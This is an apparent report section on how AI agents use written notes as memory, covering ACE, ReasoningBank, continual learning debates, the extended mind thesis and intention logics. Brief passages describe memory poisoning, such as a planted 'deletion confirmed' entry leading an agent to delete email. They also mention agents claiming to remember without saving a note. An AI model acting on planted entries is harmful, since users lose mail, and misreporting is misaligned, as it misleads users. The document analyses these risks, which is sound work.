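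Current information doesn't always stop an agent from following false notes. The Reflexion agent followed its own even though it received the correct task before every attempt. Dixit and colleagues had more success when a program extracted the failed actions from the log and gave them to the agent, so it didn't have to work out what had gone wrong. The agent's notes then usually named the right object, but it solved only 3 of the 16 tasks.

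An agent also has no way to check some notes against the present situation. It can look up a room in a calendar or test whether a tool still works, but examining a mailbox won't show whether the user has approved a deletion. To confirm that, the agent needs the user's original message or has to ask the user.

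## Can notes replace learning?

Notes can replace much of learning when someone can put the knowledge into words, such as a rule for using a tool or a warning about a website. In tests, agents that wrote lessons for themselves usually completed more tasks than agents without notes. We can learn little from these tests about skills that people struggle to describe, and critics expect notes to fail for those skills. Training a model on past experience might teach it such skills, but changes to its weights are much harder to inspect, correct or undo than notes.

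### The saxophone argument

In an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel argues that users can teach a language model only by improving its written instructions after it fails. He compares this to teaching the saxophone through notes. A student tries to play, and at the first mistake the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. When that student fails too, the teacher improves the notes for the next one. Patel thinks no student would ever learn to play this way.

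The argument has three premises. Much skill is tacit, meaning people have it but can't fully state it. A student finds a good tone by blowing, listening and adjusting. Notes also leave out things that someone could have stated. Patel describes Claude Code reversing a hard-won optimisation because the compaction summary left out the reason for it. Finally, reading about a mistake doesn't change a person the way making and correcting it does. Patel's video editors became very good by noticing small things in their own work.

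Patel had also seen a model improve within a session. When they wrote an essay together, the model's first few paragraphs were bad, so Patel rewrote them and showed it the new versions. Its suggestions then got better, but it lost this sense of Patel's style when the session ended.

This example partly counts against the argument, because the model picked up the style from text in its context, with no change to its weights. A file of rejected drafts next to Patel's rewrites might carry more of that style into the next session than a description would. The saxophone students are also complete beginners, whereas a language model is more like an experienced player joining a new band, who can make good use of a written note that the drummer speeds up in the second chorus.

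Patel restated the argument in August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. This time the students write notes for one another, and Patel says "there's no sequence of text they could write together" that would let a later student play well at the first attempt. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* gives a more technical reason why a bigger context window wouldn't be enough. A model that learns from context can only choose among explanations it can already represent, so more text won't help if the right one isn't among them. That may seriously limit a model's ability to discover new ideas, but learning one team's preferences seldom requires a new idea.

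### Are long contexts and good notes enough?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He described learning from context as a slightly weaker and shorter-term version of learning on the job, and pointed out that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. He said users of Claude Code rarely complain that it doesn't know their codebase. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the codebase serves as an external memory. Amodei took this as support for his view, since the model gets from reading the code what a new employee might take six months to learn.

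Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many jobs have records that good. For video editing, Amodei expects a future agent to read the channel's past interviews, edit history and viewers' reactions, and to ask the staff questions. This plan relies more on records of the work than on notes about it. Amodei thought that training beforehand and learning from context might be enough, but wasn't certain, and saw a good chance that continual learning, in which a single model learns on the job, would be solved within a year or two.

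*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay from 2026, describes how notes could fill the gap. After each task, the agent writes short notes that always stay in its context and longer documentation that it can look up. Suppose the context window holds a million tokens, the work needs half of it, and the agent does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each. The notes fill the other half in

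500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

By then, the developer may have released a better model, which takes over the notes and shortens them. The essay's figures are invented, and it describes them as close to the worst case.

But a note can fit in the context window and still have little influence. GPT-4o, for example, missed most of TriggerBench's reminders in conversations that took up only a fifth of the space this plan sets aside for notes. The essay concedes that current models aren't very good at writing or using notes, partly because a model has to guess what a fresh copy of itself won't know. It proposes training them to do this. A model would write notes after a task, fresh copies would use those notes on similar and unrelated tasks, and the training would reward the model based on how well the copies did. The essay only sketches this proposal and reports no experiment.

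Other replies accept that models should learn by updating their weights but see fewer obstacles. In a comment on Patel's first essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested that fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) with some reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use feature.

Patel has since accepted that slow learning matters less for common tasks. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Developers can still afford that much training for common tasks because they spread the cost over billions of sessions. They can't prepare in the same way for knowledge that exists in only one workplace,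 so an agent's notes have to supply it.

### How ACE builds a playbook

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, tested how much an agent can gain from lessons it writes itself. Their method, ACE, builds up a "playbook" of short entries, each with a strategy, a fact about the subject or a common mistake. One model plays three roles:

1. The Generator attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it.
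2. The Reflector examines the attempt and works out what to learn from it.
3. The Curator turns these lessons into a few new or revised entries.

Ordinary software then merges the entries into the playbook. It also counts how often the Generator has marked each entry as helpful or harmful, and removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings.

The team tested ACE on AppWorld, where agents use simulated versions of everyday apps such as email. An agent running DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% across four measures of success. With a playbook from a separate set of training tasks, it scored 59.4%. That playbook drew on the correct answers to the training tasks, but the agent still scored 57.2% when it learned without them, because it could see whether its code had worked. When the context was filled with worked examples instead of a playbook, the score rose to only 46.0%.

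Most of the gain didn't depend on the more elaborate parts of the method. The agent still scored 55.1% without the separate Reflector and with only one pass through the training tasks.

Without reliable feedback, however, the lessons could do harm. In one financial test, the model had to label items in company reports with one of 139 types. When it learned during the test without seeing the correct answers, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Unlike wrong code, which often produces an error message, a wrong label gave the model no sign of its mistake, so it could easily write a lesson based on that mistake.

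### How one rewrite erased the lessons

ACE makes small edits to its notes to avoid a problem its team saw in an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, where a model rewrites all its notes at every step. After 60 steps on AppWorld, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no notes.

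The long notes had therefore added only 3 percentage points, and a single rewrite lowered the score by 9.6. It is odd that the short version did worse than no notes, since an agent could ignore 122 tokens of vague advice. Perhaps the advice was misleading without the details that had qualified it, but the team doesn't explain this. This was also a case study of one run, so it can't show how often such collapses happen.

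Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse and consider it a risk whenever a model rewrites its whole memory. The puzzle-solving agents that kept revising their lessons had a similar problem, but their accuracy declined more slowly, over several rounds. ACE greatly reduces the risk of a sudden loss because a bad edit affects only a few entries. Its duplicate removal could still be dangerous for standing constraints. "Delete newsletters" and "never delete newsletters" probably have similar embeddings, so the software might treat them as duplicates and keep the wrong one.

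### Can agents learn from written accounts of failure?

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent benefits from reading notes on its past tasks, including its failures. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded, then writes several lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice. The lessons include strategies from successful tasks and warnings from failed ones. Before the next task, the software finds the most relevant lessons by embedding search and adds them to the agent's instructions.

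| Test | Model | Success without memory | Success with ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| SWE-Bench-Verified (fixing software) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| SWE-Bench-Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% |

The agents also needed fewer steps. On Mind2Web, however, the lessons did little to help agents complete whole tasks on unfamiliar kinds of website. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 1.6% of these tasks with ReasoningBank and 1.0% without it.

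Notes on failures did seem to help. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes, and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. The gain from adding failures is only about six tasks, so the result needs repeating. An older system that stores routines did worse with failures added, falling from 44.4% to 42.2%. Failures may help only if the model works out from them what to avoid.

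The judge was right only 72.7% of the time, but simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar results. This is more encouraging than ACE's result on financial labels. One possible reason is that advice such as "check that the search covered every page" is sound even if the judge misjudged the attempt that prompted it.

### Lessons or the full history?

Both projects found that written lessons beat stored examples of past work, but results from a newer test, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), suggest the opposite. The test gave leading models sequences of expert-checked tasks and measured how much they improved with experience, separately from how capable they were at the start. Agents that kept their earlier work in context did better than those with dedicated memory systems. Agents of both kinds often read too much into their latest observations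 or failed to reuse what they had learned.

The difference may depend partly on how much fits in the context window. ACE's comparison used as many worked examples as would fit, and AppWorld examples are long. A model with a larger window, or one that uses a long history better, has less need for lessons. This fits the earlier finding that agents with complete records usually recall more than agents with summaries. It also supports Amodei's case for long contexts more than the case for short notes.

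### Putting experience into the weights

None of these experiments compared notes with training the same model on the same experience, but some indirect evidence favours text. The ACE team reports that GEPA, which improves a prompt by examining failures, beat a common form of reinforcement learning with up to 35 times fewer practice runs. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark by Fan and colleagues in which stored text worked better than updating the model's weights. The updated models also forgot more as interactions got longer.

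Speed is another problem for training. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) argues that an agent couldn't update its weights quickly enough to learn as it works.

A model that has learned something in its weights doesn't have to find a note first, so learning would remove one of the main causes of failure in agent memory. But a change to the weights leaves no readable record of what it replaced. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that developers can't easily edit, reverse or delete knowledge after training it into a model. If a model had learned a ban on deleting email and the user lifted it, the developer would have to retrain the model and test whether it still followed the ban.

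A compromise is to train a small separate module and leave the main weights unchanged. The best-known kind, LoRA, adds weights that software can attach or remove. *Cortex* (2026) describes systems that fetch a LoRA module for each document, and one called Cartridges that supplies a trained version of the internal states a model builds while reading. To meet the paper's standard for memory consolidation, an experience must keep affecting the model when the original text is absent, without damaging unrelated abilities. A module that software has to fetch doesn't meet this standard, and the search for the right module can fail just as a search for a note can.

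| Where the experience goes | What it retains | What it may overwrite | Can a person inspect or correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text notes | Whatever the writer put into words, including examples | Other notes, especially in a full rewrite | Yes, by reading and editing them |
| The model's main weights | Facts and skills the model can use without loading a note | Existing knowledge and skills | Only indirectly, by testing the model and training it again |
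| Separate trained modules | A document's content or a narrow skill, while the module is attached | Nothing in the main weights, though an attached module can disturb other behaviour | A person can remove the whole module, but can't read it |

In November 2026, a team led by Jiajun Fan reported that a model with 27 billion parameters had edited its own weights without a training run. Faisal (2026) explains in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* that the model examined its failures on maths problems, found an internal pattern that separated finished answers from those that ran out of tokens, and weakened that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. Downes (2026) adds in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that the researchers also gave the model a damaged version to repair, and that larger models were better at such repairs. This is an impressive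 way to fix a general fault, but storing what one user said on Monday is a different task.

Two companies recommend different approaches, and each is building the kind of product it recommends. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of Engram say they want to train a team's knowledge into the weights so that the model knows a company as a long-serving employee does. Letta's *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025) argues that agents should learn mainly by updating their context.

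Separate weights for each user could also be expensive, because a server works efficiently when it answers thousands of requests with the same weights. In the August 2026 essay, Patel roughly estimates that serving one person with a fully separate set could be over 100 times less efficient. Small modules would avoid much of this cost. Patel also warns that safety tests before release would mean less if the weights changed every day, and that users might plant hidden instructions in a shared model. Attackers can plant false notes too, but a person can read a note and delete it.

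The two methods can also work together. *Panini* (2026) suggests using a text store to decide what to train into a model's weights, starting with the people and things that come up most often. Information would stay in the notes first, so people could correct mistakes before training.

### What notes carry well and badly

ACE's results on two financial tests suggest that notes may suit some kinds of knowledge better than others. In one test the model did calculations, and the other was the labelling test with 139 types. With correct answers to learn from, the playbook raised accuracy by 18 points on the calculations, from 67.5% to 85.5%, but by less than 8 points on the labels. Without correct answers, it raised accuracy by 15.5 points on the calculations and 0.4 points on the labels. A formula is easy to write down in full, while the difference between two similar labels may be clearer from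 many examples than from any rule. But the tests also differed in how easily the model could check its work, so the results only weakly support Patel's first premise.

Notes also worked well for the quirks of particular tools and websites. A model can't know these from its training, but it can use them as soon as it reads about them. Notes add little when the model needs only one simple rule. The ACE paper gives the example of Game of 24, a number puzzle in which a single reusable strategy may be enough.

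The experiments are least informative about taste and judgement. a16z's *Why we need continual learning*, an investor's essay from April 2026, argues that some knowledge is too tacit for language and has to go into the model's weights. That may be right, but tasks involving websites, code and financial reports are poor tests of it. A better experiment would give one agent an editor's notes, give another the editor's past cuts, and train a third on those cuts. The editor would then judge their work without knowing which agent produced it.

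Notes should work well for a rule such as a ban on deleting email, which is short and explicit, applies to one user, and may be lifted by that user at any time. Agents fail to follow such rules mostly because they don't look for the note or don't recognise when it applies. Looking for notes and recognising when they apply are habits that are the same for every user, so developers can train them in advance. The small model that Xu and colleagues trained on everyday timelines had learned such a habit, and it rarely intervened when nobody needed help.

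## Is a notebook part of the mind that uses it?

Some philosophers think a notebook can hold some of its owner's beliefs, as the owner's brain does. A memory file that the scaffold always loads meets most of their conditions, while a searchable store meets fewer. It is harder to say whose beliefs an agent's notes would be, because the model that reads them starts fresh each session. Even notes that belong to a mind may be wrong, as people's beliefs often are.

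### Inga and Otto

In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Clark and Chalmers imagine two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He finds the museum's address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street too.

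Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. This was a standing belief, which a person holds without having it in mind at the time. Most beliefs are like this. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto had one too:

1. Stored information counts as a standing belief because of how it guides a person's reasoning and actions.
2. The address in the notebook guides Otto in the same way that the address in memory guides Inga.
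3. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address.
4. Otto therefore believed it before he looked it up, and part of his belief was in the notebook.

The extended mind thesis holds that a notebook can be part of the mind that uses it. It doesn't imply that the notebook thinks or is conscious, and Clark and Chalmers allow that experiences may depend only on the brain.

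An obvious objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns the address itself by reading. Clark and Chalmers reply that we don't explain Inga's walk by saying she believed the address was in her memory. Otto uses his notebook as habitually as Inga uses her memory, so adding a belief about where the address is stored is equally pointless in his case. The reply depends on that habit, and Clark and Chalmers would be much less willing to credit a standing belief to someone who consults a guidebook once.

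They also describe Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, and so walks there. Since the two brains are the same, the difference in belief must come from the notebooks. Two agent sessions can come closer to this than any two people could, because they can run on exactly the same weights and receive the same request. One may ask before deleting email while the other doesn't, because only one memory file contains the ban.

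### The parity principle and the four conditions

Clark and Chalmers defend this equal treatment of brain and notebook with the parity principle, which holds that a process outside the head is part of thinking if we would readily call it that were it inside the head. Their example is the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Pressing a button to turn a shape takes about 300 milliseconds, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players press the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit, so pressing it replaces some of the imagining they would otherwise do.

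The principle rules out location as a reason to exclude something, but it doesn't admit every useful tool. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case:

1. **Constant use:** Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. **Direct availability:** He can get the information without difficulty.
3. **Automatic endorsement:** He accepts what he reads there without checking it.
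4. **Past endorsement:** The information is there because he consciously accepted it at some earlier time.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure about the fourth condition, past conscious endorsement, because people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering with their memories. The other three conditions come in degrees. If a person often answers "I don't know" without opening their diary, its contents count less clearly as beliefs. Clark uses only the first three in *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the thesis. A book in a home library doesn't qualify on this version. Neither does searching Google on a phone, because people don't automatically believe what they find.

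### Is the notebook only a tool?

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, mock the extended mind thesis by imagining a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because a mathematician is using it. They argue that one thing can interact closely with another without being part of it, as nerve cells do when they make muscles contract. They call it the coupling-constitution fallacy to infer from such interaction that one thing is part of the other, and say that extended mind theorists need an account of what makes a process cognitive.

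Adams and Aizawa hold that a cognitive process must involve content that doesn't depend on convention. The words in Otto's notebook mean something only because people agree on what words mean, while the states of Inga's brain have meaning without any such agreement. Clark replies that not every part of a mental process needs this sort of content. He argues that if Martians had brains that stored pictures of printed words and read them later, we would surely call this memory. Adams and Aizawa answer that they never required such content in every part of a process. They claim only that a process with none isn't cognitive.

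They still disagree about what to count as the process. The notebook alone has only conventional content, but Otto and the notebook together have both kinds. Clark accepts that a notebook alone isn't a cognitive system, and points out that a single neuron isn't one either.

The charge of fallacy is fair against anyone who argues from close interaction alone. But Clark and Chalmers also rely on functionalism, the view that anything that plays the role of a belief is a belief. Readers who reject functionalism have no reason to accept their conclusion. Still, Adams and Aizawa concede that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes something cognitive, so they can't easily show that playing the role of a belief isn't enough to be one.

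### Is external memory memory?

The philosopher Robert Rupert objects that notebooks lack the characteristic features of human memory. For instance, similar memories interfere with one another, but writing a second address in a notebook doesn't make the first harder to read. He concludes that external records and human memory need different explanations, and prefers the view that the mind stays in the head and relies heavily on tools.

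Clark replies that these marks are details of how human memory happens to work. He argues that an alien whose memories never interfered with one another would still have beliefs. This seems right about belief, but it doesn't refute Rupert's alternative, which explains Otto's walk equally well. Both views predict that Otto will get lost without his notebook, so we can't decide between them by watching what he does, or what an agent does when it loses its memory file.

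Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, points out that human memory itself meets only one of the four conditions, constant access. People store things they never believed, and at any given moment they can't retrieve much of what they have stored. They also don't automatically accept what they recall, but judge it, often without noticing, by how detailed it is, how easily it came to mind and where it probably came from. Loader (2013), in *Is my memory an extended notebook?*, similarly objects that the story treats Inga's memory as if it were a notebook.

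Michaelian then loosens the conditions to fit human memory, and Otto's notebook still meets them. But the looser conditions leave out what Michaelian considers the main difference. People design notebooks to preserve information unchanged, while human memory reconstructs the past and alters records as it stores and retrieves them. Michaelian therefore concludes that external memory resembles memory but isn't memory.

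This conclusion weakens the extended mind thesis less than it might seem to. Michaelian accepts that if some part of the brain preserved information as a notebook does, we would call that part cognitive. By the parity principle, the notebook could then be part of Otto's mind without being part of his memory. Clark also accepts that human recall is reconstructive, but argues that once Otto has an address, it guides him in the same way wherever it came from.

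### How agents' notes measure up

The table applies Clark and Chalmers's conditions to three kinds of agent notes. It omits the word "consciously" from the fourth condition because nobody knows whether language models are conscious.

| Condition | Always-loaded memory file | Searchable store | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Largely met | Met only if a search precedes each relevant action | Largely met, but only within one task |
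| Direct availability | Met, within the scaffold's size limits | Often not met | Met until compaction |
| Automatic endorsement | Largely met | Largely met | Largely met |
| Past endorsement | Met for entries the agent wrote | Doubtful if another model wrote the entries | Met |

An always-loaded file is in the model's context at every step, while Otto has to open his notebook to read it. But the model can still fail to use what is in its context, as the inbox experiment showed. "Constant use" therefore needs to mean that the file regularly influences what the agent does, not just that the scaffold loads it.

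Direct availability is the main problem for a searchable store. Clark and Chalmers imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory has a slow connection to the rest of her brain. They say she still believes what she can retrieve, but they would hesitate to say so if she had to struggle and often failed. An agent that searches for "send the update to Anna" and misses the rule about board members is in that position. The store might therefore be only partly inside the agent's mind, since it could count as holding the agent's beliefs about facts that searches easily find but not about rules they usually miss.

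The third condition fits agents quite well, although most models in the room-booking test followed a current calendar entry rather than a plain, outdated note.

Notes that look alike can differ in whether the agent endorsed them in the past. The agent has never endorsed a rule that a developer wrote in CLAUDE.md, so the rule is more like an employer's instruction than a diary entry. The agent may also have had no part in accepting notes from Mem0, because another model wrote them. A scratchpad best meets the condition of past endorsement, because the agent writes and reads it in the same session. But it disappears with the context, so it can't hold a standing belief from one day to the next.

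### Who plays the part of Otto?

A belief has to belong to someone. In the story, that someone is clearly Otto, who wakes up each day as the same person, with the same wishes and the habit of opening his notebook. It is much less clear who would have the beliefs in an agent's notes.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, examine this problem with a system they call Digital Andy, which answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They put passages from 58 of Clark's publications in a retrieval store. For each question, an app searches the store and gives GPT-3.5 the question and the results. When told to impersonate Clark, the model could explain who Otto was without the passages, but it could state that Clark had a cat named Lolo only with them.

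They first argue that what matters is whether the stored text influences the answer, not whether the model already knew some of it. Inga, for example, could look up an address that she also remembered, and she would still be relying on the notebook at that moment.

Their second worry is that Otto opens his own notebook, whereas the app searches on the model's behalf. The app also receives the user's question and delivers the answer, so the model might equally be an extension of the app. They conclude that Digital Andy isn't an extended system, but add that this is the lead author's view and that the three disagree about how important the problem is. This second problem wouldn't arise for a model that decides when to search.

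If this verdict is correct, files in Anthropic's memory tool would, surprisingly, pass because Claude chooses which ones to open, even though it may never open the one it needs. An always-loaded file would fail because the scaffold loads it, even though it meets the original conditions better.

Inga doesn't deliberately start all her recollections, since things she sees can also remind her. This is a good reason to doubt that the model has to start the search. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark also rejects the idea that the mind is only the part that makes the final decision. By that standard, Inga's stored memories wouldn't be part of her mind either, since they don't make decisions.

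The fresh start is a bigger difficulty. There are at least three candidates for Otto's part:

- **The model's weights** last from one session to the next, but they usually serve many users at once. If one user's file bans deleting email and another's permits it, the weights can't be what holds both beliefs.
- **A single session** has only one user's notes. But it doesn't exist overnight, so it can't hold a belief then, and it didn't write the notes it inherits. To a new session, yesterday's file is more like a letter from someone else than a diary.
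- **The whole system** of model, scaffold and files does last. It can be idle overnight and keep its beliefs, as Inga does when she is asleep.

The whole system is the best candidate for the believer, but this makes the agent's case different from Otto's. Otto exists before he buys a notebook, which then extends his mind, while an agent's files are part of the whole system from the start and may be most of what distinguishes one user's agent from another's. Clark and Chalmers say that the notebook is central to Otto's identity, but he also has a body, habits and the memories he hasn't lost. If a developer gives an agent's files to a different company's model, little may remain of the old agent except the notes, and it is unclear whether the same believer still exists.

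All this assumes that a language model can have beliefs, with or without notes. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) approach that question in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* by examining models' internal representations and their dispositions to act. Smart and colleagues avoid the question by describing the model and its store as an extended computing system and leaving open whether it has a mind. The conditions can still show how closely the store is integrated with the model.

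Clark has also applied the thesis to people who use AI. In an interview that Downes quotes, Clark expects people to extend their minds routinely with more personalised AI, and says that outside information counts if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows. New Scientist reports that Clark considers extending the mind this way neither good nor bad in itself, but worries about what will happen to people who depend on online services if those services become unavailable. Here, the human user corresponds to Otto, and the agent and its files correspond to his notebook.

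### The price of automatic trust

The philosopher Kim Sterelny objects that a notebook is in a shared space where other people can deceive its owner. According to Clark's account of the objection, the parts of a body evolved to cooperate, so signals inside it need little checking. Signals from outside may come from someone who benefits from misleading us, so we have developed defences against them. Otto has to use his eyes to read his notebook, and Sterelny thinks this puts the notebook outside Otto's mind.

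Clark replies that people don't always guard against deception. In experiments on change blindness, viewers fail to notice major changes to a filmed scene, and Clark suggests this is because they treat the scene as a stable store of information they can consult again. He argues that the notebook's place in Otto's mind depends on whether Otto actually treats it with suspicion. If someone began altering it and Otto became cautious, it would stop being part of his mind.

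The trust that makes a notebook part of Otto's mind also exposes him to false entries. Suppose someone plants the words "deletion confirmed" in an agent's memory file. If the agent relies on the file automatically, the planted words count as one of its beliefs under the first three conditions. They fail the fourth because the agent never accepted them, but the agent would still delete the email. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had inserted, but decline to give a general answer.

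Clark suggests that if Otto doesn't worry about forged entries, this may be because his notebook is already secure enough. That explanation is reasonable for someone who has used the same notebook safely for years, but a model in a new session has no such experience with its file. Its tendency to trust the file comes from training and the scaffold's instructions, so it isn't evidence about who has been able to edit the file. An agent that saves text from emails and websites may also give strangers far more opportunities to plant entries than Otto does.

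An agent that checked the source of every note would be safer, but on Clark's view its notes would count less as its beliefs. Michaelian's account of human memory suggests a way to avoid this trade-off. If people judge what they recall before accepting it and it still counts as their own, an agent could check its notes without excluding them from its mind. A label showing who supplied a note would then partly serve the same purpose as people's judgments about where a memory came from.

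### Belonging to a mind and being reliable

A note can be part of a mind and still be wrong. Twin Otto's notebook has the museum on 51st Street instead of 53rd, and he believes this as firmly as Otto believes the correct address. Clark and Chalmers require that a notebook be easily available when its owner needs it, but not that its entries be true. An agent's memory file could meet all four of their conditions and still contain a ban that the user lifted last week.

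A device can also be reliable without being part of the agent's mind. A hook that blocks the delete command is one example. Another is a carefully maintained calendar, which may be more accurate than anything in the agent's notes, although the agent consults it only occasionally and double-checks what it finds.

If a scaffold always loads a rule, there is a stronger case for counting the rule among the agent's beliefs, and the agent is also more likely to follow it. Automatic endorsement helps in the same way when a note is true but makes matters worse when it is false. A user deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a mailbox needs to know how often its notes are correct and how often it acts on them, and can't learn either from the extended mind thesis. The thesis is also about belief, and an agent that believes the user has banned deletions may still not intend to wait.

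## What would make a note a commitment?

A note becomes a commitment only if something keeps its decision settled until there is good reason to reopen it. An intention does this for a person. A note is evidence that someone made a decision, but its reader still has to decide whether to follow it. Software can do part of the enforcement by starting a task at a set time or blocking a forbidden command. On one benchmark, a store of structured intentions made agents considerably more reliable. But these methods depend on conditions that a program can recognise, and they enforce an entry even when it is mistaken.

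### What an intention does

Suppose a software team decides not to release new versions of its product on Fridays, just before the weekend. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman explains how a decision like this differs from a wish. A team can rationally want both to release a feature on Friday and to have a quiet weekend, but once it has decided, it can't sensibly plan for both.

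The decision settles a question, so the team stops debating Friday releases and starts working out how to finish testing by Thursday. It also resists reconsideration, so the team doesn't normally reopen the debate if a feature is ready early one Friday. And it rules out incompatible options, so when a customer proposes a Friday launch, the team suggests another day without comparing the two.

Bratman thinks people need intentions because they have little time to deliberate and have to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves. AI agents have the same problem, since their work in each session depends on decisions from earlier sessions that they can access only through notes.

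### When may an agent drop a goal?

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), turned Bratman's account into a logic for artificial agents. They specify how committed an agent is by stating when it may give up a goal. An agent *x* has a persistent goal *p* if it wants *p* to become true, believes that *p* isn't true yet, and will go on wanting it until it believes either that *p* has come true or that it never will. In symbols:

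P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE[ BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p) ]

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and □¬p means that *p* will always be false. BEFORE[a, b] means *a* has to happen before *b* can. An intention is a persistent goal of having done something knowingly, so doing it by accident doesn't count.

An agent with such a goal is fanatical, because it would keep pursuing it even after the reason for the goal had gone. Cohen and Levesque therefore add a version that depends on a background condition, such as "the user still wants this". The agent can then drop the goal if it has achieved it, knows it is impossible, or no longer finds it relevant, according to Agent Communications Vault's online summary, *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*.

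The definition excludes a mistake known as the Little Nell problem, after an example by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. An agent plans to rescue Nell from an oncoming train. Having made the plan, it concludes that Nell will be safe, so it drops the plan as unnecessary. A persistent goal would last until the agent believed Nell was already safe. The agents that wrote "I'll remember that" without saving a note made a similar mistake.

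When a summary omits a rule, the agent stops pursuing the goal without believing any of the three things that would justify stopping, so by this standard it was never committed to the goal.

The definition fits a standing constraint less well. Tidying an inbox is a goal to achieve, whereas a ban on deleting email is already satisfied at the start and has to be maintained. The definition is easy to adapt so that the agent keeps avoiding unapproved deletions until it believes the user has approved them or lifted the ban. A harder problem is that every condition for dropping the ban depends on what the agent believes. If a stranger's email convinces the agent that the user has confirmed the deletion, the agent may drop the ban without violating any of Cohen and Levesque's conditions. A commitment to a user therefore needs a further condition on where that belief came from.

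### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed a related logic in 1991, with intentions as a separate attitude alongside beliefs and goals. The slide set *Intentionality* lists both logics among the main frameworks for "belief, desire and intention" agents. Rao and Georgeff distinguished three strategies for keeping an intention. The table applies them to an agent that intends to release a new version for a customer.

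| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Keeps trying after the only server has gone for good |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded or can't succeed | Stops when the server has gone, but keeps trying after the customer cancels |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or it no longer has the goal | Stops once the cancellation has removed the goal |

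An agent that works for someone else should usually be open-minded about that person's goals, meaning that it should drop an intention if that person gives up the goal behind it. If the agent goes by its own goals instead, a careless summary that changes them will make it drop the intention even though the customer still wants the release.

These strategies specify what would justify dropping an intention, but not how often the agent should check. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested different checking frequencies in 1991 with a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear. The agent scored points by reaching holes before they vanished, and the researchers measured its score as a share of the points available. A bold agent finished its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious one reconsidered after every step.

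When the grid changed slowly, bold agents did better because cautious ones lost time re-examining plans that were still good. All the agents did worse as the grid changed faster, but the bold ones declined more, and eventually the cautious ones overtook them. By then, bold agents were often walking towards holes that no longer existed. The results also depended on how long planning took. Bold agents improved if they reconsidered as soon as their target disappeared, which gave them most of the benefit of caution without the constant checking.

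The only drawback of reconsidering in Tileworld was the time it took, but a language model that reconsiders a rule can also reach the wrong answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule has lapsed on 1 occasion in 100. An agent that always follows it makes one mistake in 100 occasions, while an agent that reconsiders every time and judges wrongly 5% of the time makes five. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, constant reconsideration helps only when the agent misjudges less often than the rule lapses. For a ban on irreversible deletion, wrongly deleting is much worse than wrongly waiting, so the case for following the rule without reconsidering it is even stronger.

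### Keeping a decision or reading about one

The Tileworld agents carried their own plans from one step to the next, but an agent in a new session has to read about a plan. Philosophers have debated whether that difference matters.

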